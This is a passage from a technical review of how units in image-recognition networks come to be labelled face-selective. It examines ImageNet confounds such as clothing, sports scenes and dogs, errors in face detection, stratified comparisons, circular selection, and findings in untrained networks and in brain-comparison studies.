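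Six images only illustrate the idea, but O'Mahony and colleagues also tried it on a network that recognises blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1% of its training images showed blond men. They sorted images from the middle range into three clusters, and one of these exposed the problem because it consisted of blond people with features such as short hair and a masculine jaw. When they retrained the network's last layer on a balanced selection from the middle range, its accuracy for the group it had handled worst rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, while its average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%.

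O'Mahony and colleagues studied only output units and left hidden layers to future work. A hidden unit's top images could also be misleading. They might all be close-up portraits while shirts on hangers produce half the unit's maximum response. Many hidden units cannot have a negative response, so no change of sign marks the middle of their range, and a researcher has to sample images at several response levels.

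### Comparing units with the concepts expected for a class

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, started from a class and asked what a network should use to recognise it. For "ox", they listed valid concepts, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and spurious ones, such as a palm tree, a cart and an Indian person.

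SemanticLens first collects a unit's top images, about 30 in the ImageNet experiments, and crops each to the part that contributed to the response. A model like CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and SemanticLens averages the vectors. It then measures how similar this average is to each concept on the valid and spurious lists and subtracts the similarity to an empty text, so a positive result means that the concept fits better than no description. Each unit gets two scores, one for its best match among the valid concepts and one for its best match among the spurious ones. A separate calculation estimates how much the unit contributes to the network's score for the class.

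In a ResNet-50, some of the units that contributed to "ox" matched palm trees, carts or Indian people. Dreyer and colleagues tested this with generated pictures that contained these things but no ox. When a picture contained only one of them, the network's "ox" score was almost always lower than for real photographs of oxen. When it contained all three, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half of the time. They also examined 26 other classes and found that the network used a spurious or background concept for every one, such as snow for "shovel" or a child for "screwdriver".

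This check depends on what is on the lists. Dreyer and colleagues found the palm trees and the Indian people by looking through units that matched none of their earlier descriptions. Someone checking face-selective units could list eyes and noses as valid and collars, jerseys and dogs as spurious, but would still have to look at the units that match neither list.

The cropping should help when top images share several things, because it can separate a shirt from the face above it. But it removes only parts that contributed less than 1% as much as the strongest part, so some of the face may remain. An average can also hide two preferences. If half the crops show dogs and half show shirts, their average may fit neither word well. Dreyer and colleagues therefore also split each unit's top images into two clusters and measured how much the clusters differ.

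### Evaluations of the names

Checking a name on every image in a large collection takes a lot of work, so some researchers use a sample of half top images and half random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this mixture makes even correlation, the best of their 18 measures, less reliable. On units with a known function, correlation's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.66. When they made a correct name too broad, correlation gave the broader name a lower score more than 99% of the time with evenly drawn images, but only 60% of the time with the mixture. The top images came from the highest 0.2% of responses but made up half of the sample, so they dominated the result.

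*Importance sampling* avoids this distortion. Researchers still show people more of the images that matter most for the score, but they weight each answer to make up for the uneven selection. If an image was ten times as likely to be selected, the answer for it counts one tenth as much. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), importance sampling cut the cost of human labelling by a factor of about 30.

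Other evaluations use generated images, which need no labelling. *LINE* (2026) presents a method for naming units in repeated rounds with a language model. It also describes a widely applicable test called CoSy, which compares a unit's responses to generated pictures of the proposed concept with its responses to ordinary photographs. CoSy has two scores. One is the probability that a generated picture produces a stronger response than an ordinary photograph, and the other is based on the difference between the average responses to the two sets.

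Both kinds of score tend to favour names that are too narrow. When Oikarinen and colleagues made correct names too narrow, the first score fell noticeably in only 53% of cases and the second in 60%. Generated images don't help. A generator given the name "human face" makes no dogs, so a unit that responds to both human faces and dogs passes easily. Hoang and colleagues' score has the same weakness unless the relatives include dogs.

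Testing an explanation on new images is also of limited use if those images all come from the top of the unit's range. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a test on 800 visual units in InternVL 2.5, a model that answers questions about images. A program explained each unit from five of its top 20 images, then used the explanation to predict the unit's responses to five others from the same 20. The score, which is higher when the predictions are closer to the real responses, was 0.148, compared with 0.132 when the explanations came from five random images, so seeing the top images helped very little. A unit's responses to its top 20 images may be too similar to predict from a few words. The test also didn't check predictions for images that excite the unit less.

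### "Face" features in recent work

Many researchers now study sparse features instead of a network's original units. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's values as a much longer list, in which only a few entries are active for any given part of an image. Each entry is a sparse feature, and researchers can name it the same way they name a unit.

In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) still named features based on their strongest responses. For each feature, they found the images that activated it most, cut out the patches where it was most active, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a short name for what the patches shared. Their examples include features for faces, towers and flags.

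Yan and colleagues used the names only to sort the features into 64 groups, which help a model focus on the parts of an image that matter for a question. On a test of counting and spatial judgement, the model scored 78.5% unmodified, 80.9% with groups based on the names and 78.6% with random groups. So the names contain useful information about which features belong together. But this doesn't show that the individual names are right, because a feature called "faces" that actually responds to collars would probably still be grouped with other features for people and be useful there.

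### A procedure for checking a name

Before testing a name such as "face", a researcher should list other names that might fit the unit. Many will describe things visible in the top images, such as a collar, long hair or a grass pitch. The list should also include a broader name ("person"), a narrower one ("smiling face"), combinations such as "face or dog", and the next-best names from a program like CLIP-Dissect. A researcher who adds names after seeing the test results can easily find one that fits by chance.

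The researcher then divides the images into two sets, one for finding names and one for testing them. Photographs from the same match or photo session should go in the same set, or the test set will contain near-copies of the images used to find the name. The researcher then ranks the test images by the unit's response and samples from every level, including the lowest. Someone who doesn't know the responses marks which of the listed things each image shows.

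In an invented example, the test set has 10,000 images and the researcher draws 100 from each of four levels:

| Response level | Images at this level | Sampled images with a human face | Sampled images with a collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 | 90 | 88 |
| Next 9% | 900 | 40 | 80 |
| Next 40% | 4,000 | 15 | 5 |
| Lowest 50% | 5,000 | 10 | 1 |

On the top images alone, "face" does slightly better than "collar". To score the names on the whole range, the researcher counts each sampled image as 1, 9, 40 or 50 images, depending on its level. The test set then contains an estimated 90 + 360 + 600 + 500 = 1,550 images with a face and 88 + 720 + 200 + 50 = 1,058 with a collar. If the threshold admits the top 10%, 1,000 images are above it, of which 450 show a face and 808 show a collar. The hit rate is 29% for "face" and 76% for "collar", and the F1 scores are 0.35 and 0.79, so "collar"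 is a much better name.

Each image from the lowest level stands for 50 others, so small differences in how well the names fit may disappear with a larger sample. If nearly every face in the collection appears with a collar, even a very large sample won't show whether "face" or "collar" is the better name, and the researcher will need photographs edited to remove one or the other.

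## How the images tie faces to sport, clothing and animals

A unit that detects collars can be mistaken for a face unit only if collars and faces tend to appear in the same images. Several groups have counted the faces in ImageNet, so we can work out how large this effect could be. Yang, Yau and colleagues made the most careful count in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2022), because they wanted to blur the faces to protect people's privacy.

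### The faces in ImageNet

Yang and colleagues started with Amazon Rekognition, an automatic detector that draws a box around each face it finds and can process the whole collection within a day for about $1,500. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then adjusted the boxes, deleted boxes without faces and added boxes around faces the detector had missed. Each worker received 50 images at a time, including three with deliberately wrong boxes, and had to start again after making two mistakes on those three.

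The result was 562,626 faces in 243,198 of the 1,431,093 images (17%). Only three of the 1,000 categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so most of these faces appear in images labelled as something else.

The share of images that contain faces ranges from 0.1% in the category "rock beauty", a saltwater fish, to 97.5% in "bridegroom". It is above 90% for "volleyball" and "military uniform", and above half in 106 categories. About 90% of the images with faces contain fewer than five faces. A few contain 100, the most that the detector reports for one image, and most of those show sports scenes with a crowd of spectators. A photograph of a player from behind can therefore count as an image with a face because of the spectators, even if their faces are only a few pixels wide.

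People seldom appear with birds (1.69% of images) or insects (1.81%), but they do appear with some fish. In *Auditing ImageNet*, Dulhanty and Wong (2019) ran a different face detector on the training images, and it detected faces in at least 15% of the images of tench, sturgeon, gar and barracouta. Most of these faces probably belong to anglers. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) found pictures of infants in 30 categories, with a very high concentration in "cradle", "crib", "bassinet" and "bib".

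### A clothing unit with a high face selectivity index

Suppose a unit responds with 1 to every image in ImageNet's clothing categories and with 0 to every other image, whether or not the image contains a face. The calculation below uses counts from Yang and colleagues' paper, but the calculation itself isn't in the paper.

ImageNet has 62,471 images in 49 clothing categories, and 58.90% of them contain a face. That makes about 36,795 clothing images with a face and 25,676 without. The unit's average responses are:

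- images with a face: 36,795 / 243,198 = 0.151
- images without a face: 25,676 / 1,187,895 = 0.022

The unit responds on average about seven times as strongly to images with faces (0.151) as to images without them (0.022). Its face selectivity index is (0.151 − 0.022) / (0.151 + 0.022) = 0.75, far above the usual cut-off of 1/3. A t-test would give a t of about 175, so the preference is not due to chance.

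Within the clothing images, however, the unit shows no preference for faces. It responds with 1 whether or not there is a face, so its index is 0.

Yang and colleagues give the share of images with faces for four other groups of categories, so the same calculation works for them:

| Group | Images | Share with a face | Face selectivity index of a unit that responds only to this group |
|---|---|---|---|
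| Clothing | 62,471 | 58.90% | 0.75 |
| Musical instruments | 33,779 | 47.64% | 0.63 |
| Wheeled vehicles | 57,055 | 35.30% | 0.45 |
| Insects | 35,097 | 1.81% | −0.83 |
| Birds | 76,536 | 1.69% | −0.85 |

Even a perfect detector of wheeled vehicles would count as face-selective, because drivers, cyclists and passers-by appear in a third of the pictures. The number of images in a group makes no difference to the index. If q is the share of the group's images that contain a face and b is the share in the whole collection, then:

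F / N = [q / (1 − q)] × [(1 − b) / b]

In ImageNet, (1 − b) / b is 4.88, so F / N reaches 2, which corresponds to an index of 1/3, when q is about 29%. Faces appear in more than half of the images in 106 categories and in more than a quarter of the images in 216, so between 106 and 216 categories exceed 29%. A unit that perfectly detected any one of these categories, and nothing else, would pass the test for face selectivity.

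On other measures, the clothing unit looks less like a face detector. Its d′ is 0.47, below the cut-off of 0.65 that Lado and Dobs used, and the correlation between its response and the presence of a face is only 0.24. Its hit rate for faces is 15%, because most images with faces aren't in a clothing category. These low scores indicate that "face" describes the unit badly, but they don't show that it detects clothing.

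A real clothing unit would also respond to clothes in images with other labels, such as the shirts in a volleyball match. People are usually wearing the clothes in those images, so the unit would probably respond to more images with faces than the imaginary one does.

### Why class labels don't separate a face from its surroundings

The label "volleyball" applies to a whole photograph and doesn't indicate where the ball is. Suppose one unit in a network detects faces and another detects sports shirts, and both respond with 2 to a photograph of a match. The network gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.4. The right answer is 1, so the error is 0.6. In simple training, the weight that connects each unit to the "volleyball" score changes by:

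learning rate × error × the unit's response

With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.1 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.12. If the two units respond equally to every training image, their weights always change by the same amount, so training cannot favour one over the other.

If faces and shirts always appear together, one unit that responds to both would work as well as two separate units. When a stronger response from a unit would raise the score for the correct class, training strengthens that unit's connections to whatever patterns are active in the part of the image it covers. These patterns may come from a player's face, shirt or arms, or from the net behind the player.

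Training on class labels therefore never directly rewards a network for separating a player's face from the shirt, the body and the court. The network can still learn to separate them indirectly if some images contain one without the other and the difference helps to predict the label. In the clothing categories, 41% of the images have no face, but a cardigan is labelled "cardigan" whether or not someone is wearing it. Training on these images favours units that detect the cardigan and ignore the face, much like the imaginary clothing unit.

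A face is also more useful for identifying a category when faces are less common in the other categories. Dulhanty and Wong cite a finding by Stock and Cisse that a network's most typical images of "basketball" showed Black people, although the category was fairly balanced by race. Stock and Cisse suspected this happened because few Black people appear in other categories.

Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that networks can usually recognize what is in an image without seeing faces. They trained 15 networks on the original images and again on images with every face blurred, and tested each on images of the same kind. Blurring faces reduced the share of test images whose correct category was among the network's top five answers by an average of 0.4 percentage points. Covering faces with grey boxes reduced it by 0.7 points. The losses from blurring were much larger for objects that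 people hold or wear over their faces, at 8.7 points for masks and 8.9 for harmonicas.

The averages understate how useful faces are, because about 83% of the images had no face to blur. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues blurred faces only in the test images for 24 networks trained on the original images, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average. Blurring couldn't have changed the results for images without a face, so the whole loss came from images with one. If those were 17% of the test images, accuracy on them fell by about 4 points.

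Part of that loss may come from blurring the area around the face. Yang and colleagues enlarged each box by a tenth of its diagonal on every side before blurring, so the blur will often have covered some hair or a collar too.

Sports categories provide more direct evidence. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, studied three networks that divide each image into 196 square patches. They removed one patch at a time and measured how much the network's confidence in the right category dropped. They divided the largest drop from a patch outside the labelled object by the largest drop from a patch inside it. Suppose the labelled object is a ball and the confidence is 0.90. If removing the patch with a player's head lowers the confidence to 0.60 and removing the patch with the ball lowers it to 0.80, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.10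 = 3, so the head affects the network's confidence more than the ball does.

For images that all three networks classified correctly, the average ratio was between 0.35 and 0.68, depending on the network. For "ping-pong ball" it was between 3.2 and 4.8, and for "puck" between 3.1 and 3.8. "Volleyball", "basketball" and "rugby ball" each had one of the ten highest ratios in two of the three networks. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred images and found that in sports pictures the networks tended to focus on the person instead of the object.

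These ratios don't show whether the face, the shirt or the body mattered, because one patch can contain parts of all three. A small object such as a ping-pong ball may fill only one patch or less, so a network often has to use the rest of the scene.

Dogs are linked to human faces mainly because their faces look similar. To tell ImageNet's dog breeds apart, a network has to detect the details of their heads, but no label requires it to distinguish a person's eyes and nose from a dog's.

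### What localizers leave out

A localizer avoids the crowds and sports courts found in ImageNet photos, but it leaves out a lot because it has few categories. The one in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* has 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects (all cars or guitars) and written characters, plus 144 scrambled pictures.

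None of these categories is for animals, and the bodies are probably all human. *Long-term neural and physiological phenotyping of a single human* describes a similar localizer from Kalanit Grill-Spector of Stanford University, whose categories are human bodies, human limbs, faces, houses, places, cars, guitars, words and numbers. A unit that detects the head of any animal, including humans, could therefore pass every comparison.

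*Contrastive learning* used a second set of 400 colour pictures with a wider range of objects. The face-selective units still responded strongly to faces, which makes it less likely that they were classed as face-selective only because cars and guitars were a poor comparison. The second set also had no separate category for animals, so it doesn't show whether the units respond more strongly to human faces than to dogs' faces.

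Other localizers from brain research also lack animals. The categories in *Active vision is linked to category selectivity in the individual brain* are faces, bodies, limbs, made-up words, houses and cars. *Are global and specific interindividual differences in cortical thickness associated with facets* describes a task with faces, tools, places and body parts. The omission matters more when researchers apply such a test to a network trained on ImageNet, because much of its training consisted of telling animals apart.

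Localizers differ in how well they control for clothing. *Ventral and Dorsal Pathways Relate Differently to Visual Awareness of Body Postures* removed everything below the neck from its face pictures and the facial details from its body pictures, so a collar can't make a unit prefer those faces. Other localizers include naturalistic portraits, which may show collars. If the people in the body pictures wear clothes, a unit that detects clothing in general should respond more to bodies than to faces and fail the test for face selectivity. A unit that detects collars could still pass if the portraits include collars and the body pictures don't.

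### Errors in the face counts

To check whether faces tend to appear in the same images as clothing or animals, a researcher first has to know which images contain a face. Automatic detectors miss some faces and also detect faces where there are none.

*Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) counted faces in ImageNet with automatic detectors only. It reports that people make up about 7.6% of the collection, but this is the number of people found (101,070) divided by the number of images. Those people appeared in 83,436 images, about 6.3% of the roughly 1.33 million in the audit. Yang and colleagues found faces in 17% of images. They also included ImageNet's test images, but there are too few of these to explain the gap.

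Prabhu and Birhane's detector probably missed many small faces and faces in groups. Yang and colleagues tried several commercial detectors and chose Rekognition because it was the best at finding such faces. If 17% is right and the 6.3% contains no false detections, about 11% of the images that Prabhu and Birhane's audit treated as faceless do contain a face. A second detector in that audit gave 10.3% instead of 7.6%, but they report that it produced more false detections.

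Rekognition also made mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested it on 50 images from each of 20 categories that they expected to be difficult, and two graduate students checked every face. In ten categories of mammals, the detector marked 104 human faces that weren't there, including 32 for gorillas, 20 for Bernese mountain dogs and 12 for Irish setters. After the workers made corrections, 20 of these errors remained, seven of them for gorillas.

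In the other ten categories, which had the most detected faces, the detector missed 43 faces, ten of them in the volleyball pictures, and the workers left 19 unmarked. Yang and colleagues chose these categories because they were difficult, so the error rate for the whole collection should be lower.

Dulhanty and Wong didn't check their face detections by hand. Their detector reported faces in at least 15% of the images in some categories, including golden retrievers, cocker spaniels and Maltese dogs. Some of these faces may be the owners', but given Rekognition's mistakes with other breeds, many are probably the dogs'.

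Mistakes of this kind can make a dog unit look like a face unit. Suppose a collection has 100 images with a human face, 100 of dogs and 800 of other things, and a unit responds with 1 to dogs and 0 to everything else. Its face selectivity index is −1. Now suppose a detector marks 24 of the dog images as faces, which is the rate for Irish setters if each false face was in a different picture. The unit's average response is then 24 / 124 = 0.194 for the 124 images labelled as faces and 76 / 876 = 0.087 for the other 876. Its index rises to 0.38, which is high enough to count as face-selective.

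### Comparing responses within strata

A researcher can check a collection of probe images for such links before using it to label units. Someone who doesn't know how the units responded marks the human faces in each image, notes their size, and marks any human bodies, animals and clothing. It also helps to record whether someone is wearing the clothing. A detector can suggest face locations, but people should check them, especially in pictures of animals and crowds. Yang and colleagues have released their face annotations for ImageNet, so a researcher using it would need to add only the other labels.

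The researcher next counts how often each property occurs with and without a face. If 17% of all images contain a face but 59% of images with clothing do, clothing is a possible confound. The researcher then sorts the images into strata, groups that are alike in the possible confounds, and compares images with and without faces within each stratum.

In the table, the figures are invented and each image belongs to only one stratum:

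| Stratum | Images with a face | Average response | Images without a face | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 800 | 6.0 | 200 | 5.5 |
| Animal | 20 | 3.0 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 180 | 2.0 | 2,800 | 1.5 |
| All images | 1,000 | 5.22 | 4,000 | 1.95 |

Over all images, the unit's average response is 3.27 higher when there is a face, and its index is 0.46. Within each stratum, the difference is only 0.5. About 85% of the overall difference therefore arises because most images with faces also contain clothing, while most images without faces don't. The unit may respond slightly more to faces, but "clothing" would be a much better label for it.

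In real data, the differences usually vary between strata. The researcher can average them, weighting each stratum by its number of face images, but should also report them separately. A unit might prefer faces among images with clothing but show no preference among images of animals, and the average would hide this.

Small strata give unreliable results. If the standard deviation of the responses is 2, the standard error of the difference for the animal images is √(4/20 + 4/1,000) = 0.45. That is nearly as large as the difference, so the animal images alone don't show whether the unit prefers faces. The standard error for the clothing images is 0.16.

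Strata also control only for what someone has labeled. The clothing images may include both worn shirts and shirts on hangers. A unit that responds more strongly to worn shirts would appear to prefer faces even within this stratum, because a worn shirt usually has a face above it. Dividing the stratum into worn and unworn clothing would test this, but each further division leaves fewer images in each group.

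Some properties are unsuitable for defining strata. If a researcher compares only images with two visible eyes, a genuine face unit that works by detecting eyes may lose most of its preference for faces. Eyes are part of a face, so a response to them, unlike a response to a collar, isn't evidence of spurious selectivity. Responses to animal eyes, however, belong with responses to animals.

ImageNet's categories can serve as strata, but only if they contain enough images both with and without faces. The categories average about 1,430 images. At that size, a category with the same share of face images as "rock beauty" would have one or two images with a face, and one with the same share as "bridegroom" would have only about 36 without. Those 36 may also be unusual in other ways, for example because the photographer stood far away or behind the couple.

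## Repeating the test on new images

Strata help with confounds that someone has labeled, but a different error can occur even in a perfectly balanced set of images. A researcher makes this error by picking the units with the strongest preference for faces and then using the same images to report how strong that preference is. Neuroscientists call this circular selection, or double-dipping. To avoid it, the researcher measures the chosen units on images that were not used to choose them.

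### Why the same images inflate the result

A network always gives the same response to the same picture, so chance variation in the results comes from the choice of pictures, not from noisy measurement. Another 40 faces and 40 objects would give every unit slightly different averages, and the units that pass a test tend to be ones that happened to score higher on this sample than they would on others.

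Suppose a layer has 43,264 units and none has a real preference for faces or objects. In a test of faces against objects at p < 0.001, about 22 units will still pass in favour of faces by chance. With 40 pictures in each group, their average d′ will be about 0.8, above the cut-off of 0.65 that Lado and Dobs used, but it will be about 0 on 40 new faces and 40 new objects. With 200 pictures in each group, about 22 units will still pass, but their average d′ on the original pictures will be only 0.36.

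Real preferences also appear smaller on new images. If a group of units has a true d′ of 0.5 and is tested with 288 pictures per category, the expected t is 0.5 × 12 = 6, so only about one in six units passes a threshold of t > 7. The units that pass have an average t of about 7.5, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.63. On new images, their average d′ falls back to 0.5.

### New images of the same kind and of a different kind

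The easiest way to get new images is to set some aside before choosing any units. Testing the chosen units on these images corrects for chance patterns in the sample, but not for features that the whole set shares. If every face in the set is a pale oval in the middle of the picture, a unit that detects pale ovals will still respond more strongly to the faces in the images set aside.

Testing on an image set built differently can reveal such a unit. Janini and Cichy rechecked their units on two sets. One had colour pictures on a white background. The other had black-and-white pictures on scrambled backgrounds, with the brightness and area of the objects controlled.

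A unit can fail on the second set even if its label is correct. A face unit may respond strongly only to large faces, for example, and the new faces may be small. A smaller set also gives a lower t for the same preference, so a unit with a t of 7 on 288 pictures per category should reach only about 3.7 on 80. A researcher who required t > 7 again would reject units whose preference hadn't changed.

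### Face-selective units in untrained networks

Untrained networks make a good test case because their weights are random and they have never processed an image. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek and colleagues reported in 2021 that such networks already contain face-selective units. They removed AlexNet's classification layers, gave its filters random weights, and showed it 260 greyscale pictures each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. The pictures had scrambled backgrounds and similar brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of the other five classes, at p < 0.001 in a rank-sum test on 200 pictures per class.

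In the fifth layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units (0.58%) passed, with a standard deviation of 63 across 100 random networks. Hardly any passed in the first two layers. Sampling luck can't explain 250 units, because only about 22 would pass a single comparison at this threshold by chance, and each unit had to pass five comparisons.

Baek and colleagues tested several other explanations, including that the units respond to a single part of a face, such as an eye, wherever it appears. For this one, they used scrambled faces and "texforms", which keep the texture of a face but not its overall arrangement. The units responded more to intact faces than to either, and no more to the scrambled faces and texforms than to other non-faces.

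The result for scrambled faces is weak evidence, because only units that preferred intact faces to scrambled ones were chosen. If the 200 scrambled faces in the comparison came from the original 260, at least 140 had already been used to choose the units. The texforms are a better test because they were not used in that selection.

Baek and colleagues also tested the units on four sets of new faces: 50 held back from the original set, 16 from earlier studies of monkeys, 50 from a large collection of face photographs and 50 generated by computer. The units responded more to each set than to non-faces. As the paper describes the test, the non-face images were the same as before.

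Other checks support the finding but don't settle what the units detect. The number of face-selective units hardly changed when the spread of the random weights varied from 5% to 200% of its usual value. When Baek and colleagues combined light and dark blobs into an ideal image for the units, the image had a face-like layout. They also trained a classifier to tell faces from non-faces, using pictures they hadn't used to select the units. The classifier did almost as well with the responses of 465 face-selective units as with those of all 43,264 units in the layer. But a classifier could also detect faces from the responses of units that preferred other classes, so this doesn't show that the face-selective units are special.

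Baek and colleagues conclude that random connections may be enough to produce a primitive preference for faces, which experience could then sharpen. They don't claim that this preference matches the face selectivity of adult animals, or that faces are unique. Their untrained networks also had selective units for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including gazanias, a daisy-like flower. Classes whose pictures produced more similar responses tended to have more selective units (r = 0.59). Baek and colleagues suggest that these classes, like faces, have a simple shape that is easy to tell from others.

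### Three attempts to confirm the result

Three later studies looked for category-selective units in untrained networks and then tested them on a second set that included new non-faces:

| Study | Untrained networks | How much more a unit had to respond to faces | New images | Did the preference hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | 100 versions of AlexNet | More than to each of five classes, p < 0.001 | Four sets of faces | Yes |
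| Prince, Konkle and Alvarez | AlexNet | More than to each of five categories, p < 0.05 after correction | 400 colour pictures in five categories | No |
| Janini and Cichy | ResNet-50 | More than to objects and to scenes, p < 0.001 | One colour set and one black-and-white set | No |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty | 20 versions of four networks | More than to each of five categories, t > 3 | 320 pictures in four categories | Not consistently |

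In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, the untrained network looked fairly selective on the original localizer. In one late layer, 14.6% of its units preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% in the trained network. The average t was 6.6 in the untrained network and 13.4 in the trained one. With 288 pictures per category, a t of 6.6 corresponds to a d′ of 0.55. At that d′, the units should still have reached a t of about 3.5 on the 80 colour pictures per category, but Prince, Konkle and Alvarez found that the preferences didn't carry over.

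Janini and Cichy found the same failure in the earlier layers of trained networks, so training alone doesn't ensure that units labeled face-selective will keep their preference on new pictures. In the final layer they tested, however, the face-selective units of all eight trained networks kept their preference on both new sets. The test averaged the responses of all the chosen units, so a group can pass even if some of its units would fail alone.

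This test was also harder than the one used to choose the units. To be chosen, a unit only had to prefer faces to objects and scenes, but the new sets also included bodies and symbols. Some of the untrained network's units may have failed because of the extra categories rather than the new images.

Dipani and Ratan Murty first applied the threshold they used for trained networks, t > 7. None of the 20 untrained networks had units that met it for all three categories (faces, bodies and scenes), and several had no selective units at all. When they lowered the threshold to t > 3, they found selective units, but the units' preferences didn't consistently hold on new pictures.

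The three studies aren't fully independent. Janini and Cichy took their colour pictures from the set Prince, Konkle and Alvarez used, and Dipani and Ratan Murty's 320 pictures appear to come from it too. If something about that set puts untrained networks at a disadvantage, it could have affected all three studies. But Janini and Cichy also tested on the black-and-white localizer, and the untrained network's preferences did not hold there either.

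### What the disagreement is about

Baek and colleagues adapted their pictures from the same Stanford localizer that the later studies used, and both they and the later studies found untrained units that respond more strongly to one category than to others on at least one set of pictures. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a second set must differ from the first.

An untrained unit might respond to a pale oval with dark patches in its upper half. Suppose its average response is 1.0 to faces and 0.5 to the original hands, horns, flowers and chairs. New faces also produce 1.0, so the unit passes a test in which only the faces are new. If the second set also has new objects, such as clocks and plates, and they produce 1.0 too, the unit shows no preference for faces in that set. Baek and colleagues' strongest evidence against the later findings is their four sets of new faces, but it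 cannot rule out a unit like this.

With 200 pictures per class, the 2021 paper's threshold of p < 0.001 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.33. At that d′, a randomly chosen face produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen non-face only 59% of the time. The threshold is much closer to the lenient one that Dipani and Ratan Murty used for untrained networks (t > 3, or a d′ of 0.25 with 288 pictures) than to t > 7, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.58 with the same number of pictures.

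Lado and Dobs found that, from the seventh convolutional layer onward, different measures of selectivity agreed less with each other in an untrained VGG-16 than in a trained one. Whether an untrained unit in these layers counts as face-selective therefore depends more on which measure the researcher picks than it does for a trained unit.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the untrained units respond to a simple pattern that is present in the localizer's faces and absent from most of its other pictures. They are face-selective in that they respond more strongly to faces than to other images in a particular test, but "face detector" would be a poor name for them. A more direct test would try the units that Baek and colleagues found on new faces and new non-faces from the same source, with a separate result for each kind of non-face.

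### Two localizers and eight people

Dipani and Ratan Murty applied a similar approach to 35 trained networks. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to every other category, with t > 7 for each comparison. All 35 networks had such units, and as a group these units still responded more strongly to faces on the 320 new pictures. The researchers then asked whether a different localizer would find the same units.

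Their second localizer consisted of colour videos of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and scrambled objects. They took five frames from each video, spread evenly from start to end, and used as many pictures per category as in the first localizer. To compare the two groups of units, they calculated the intersection over union:

overlap = units found by both localizers / units found by at least one

If the first localizer finds 1,000 units, the second finds 800, and 300 are in both groups, the overlap is 300 / (1,000 + 800 − 300) = 0.20. This number depends partly on group size. If the second localizer found only 200 units, all of them among the first 1,000, the overlap would also be 0.20, even though the first localizer would confirm every unit in the smaller group. It is therefore useful to report how many units only one localizer found, as Dipani and Ratan Murty did.

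Even two samples of the same kind of picture won't identify exactly the same units, because units close to the threshold can fall on either side of it. As a baseline, Dipani and Ratan Murty randomly split each localizer's pictures in half 50 times, identified units with each half and took the median overlap between the two groups. This baseline may be too low, which would make the networks' results look better than they should. If the threshold stays at t > 7, units need a d′ above 0.82 to pass with half the pictures, instead of 0.58 with all of them, so the groups become smaller and probably less stable.

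Dipani and Ratan Murty report that the two localizers found "very different subsets" of units in the networks. In human brains, by contrast, different localizers find largely the same regions. The two researchers conclude that selectivity in current networks depends too much on the particular pictures in the test, and recommend checking whether findings hold with a second localizer.

Dipani and Ratan Murty also compared the units with brain activity. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans of eight people who each saw the same 515 everyday photographs three times. For each photograph, they averaged the responses of a network's face-selective units and, separately, the responses across each person's fusiform face area. They then correlated the two lists of 515 averages.

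Brain scans are noisy, which lowers any correlation with them, so they corrected for this:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of the first list × reliability of the second)

Reliability is how closely a list of responses matches a second list recorded when the person sees the same photographs again. A network gives the same responses each time it sees the same photographs, so its reliability is 1. If the brain's reliability is 0.81 and the measured correlation between brain and network is 0.54, the corrected correlation is 0.54 / √(0.81 × 1) = 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.60.

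To make the comparison fair, they used 485 photographs to choose the layer of each network that best matched the fusiform face area, and kept the other 515 for the test.

The median noise-corrected correlation between one person's fusiform face area and another's was 0.98. The correlation was 0.32 lower, or roughly 0.66, for SigLIP2, a vision transformer that matched the brain better overall than the other networks did. Dipani and Ratan Murty gave a lower figure for agreement between people, 0.71, in their conference abstract, but it was a median over nine brain regions and probably wasn't corrected for noise.

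An average over many units can hide differences between them, so Dipani and Ratan Murty also compared response patterns. For every pair of photographs, they measured how much the responses of individual units differed, and did the same for the small volumes of brain tissue that the scanner measures. The 515 photographs gave 132,355 differences for each network and each person. The median correlation between people was 0.99, and the best network was 0.43 below the human level. Across 25 combinations of stricter and looser thresholds for choosing units and brain tissue, the median gap for faces was never below 0.41.

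Another human brain region, such as the one that prefers bodies, often resembled the fusiform face area more closely than the face-selective units did. This may count less against the networks than it seems to, because faces in everyday photographs usually appear with bodies, so a brain region that prefers faces and one that prefers bodies will respond to many of the same pictures.

Janini and Cichy drew a more favourable conclusion from a similar comparison. They measured average responses to 40 groups of pictures in 32 people and found a mean correlation of 0.73 between their networks' face-selective units and the fusiform face area, which fell to 0.59 without the pictures of faces. The 0.73 is not far from the 0.66 for Dipani and Ratan Murty's best network, so the two papers differ partly in how they describe a moderate match. Averaging over groups also removes differences between individual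 pictures.

A gap of 0.32 is hard to interpret for someone who wants to name a unit, because a unit could detect faces perfectly and still differ from the fusiform face area, for example by responding equally to large and small faces. The individual photographs are more useful because they can show which kinds of picture cause the difference. Dipani and Ratan Murty found such differences for animal faces and for bodies with covered limbs. They also removed the category-selective units in a separate test, and the results suggested that these units don't play the role their labels imply.

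### When the new images share the confound

A preference that holds on a second set can still have the wrong name. Suppose a unit responds with 1 to any picture that shows a collar and with 0 to every other picture. A researcher tests it on three sets:

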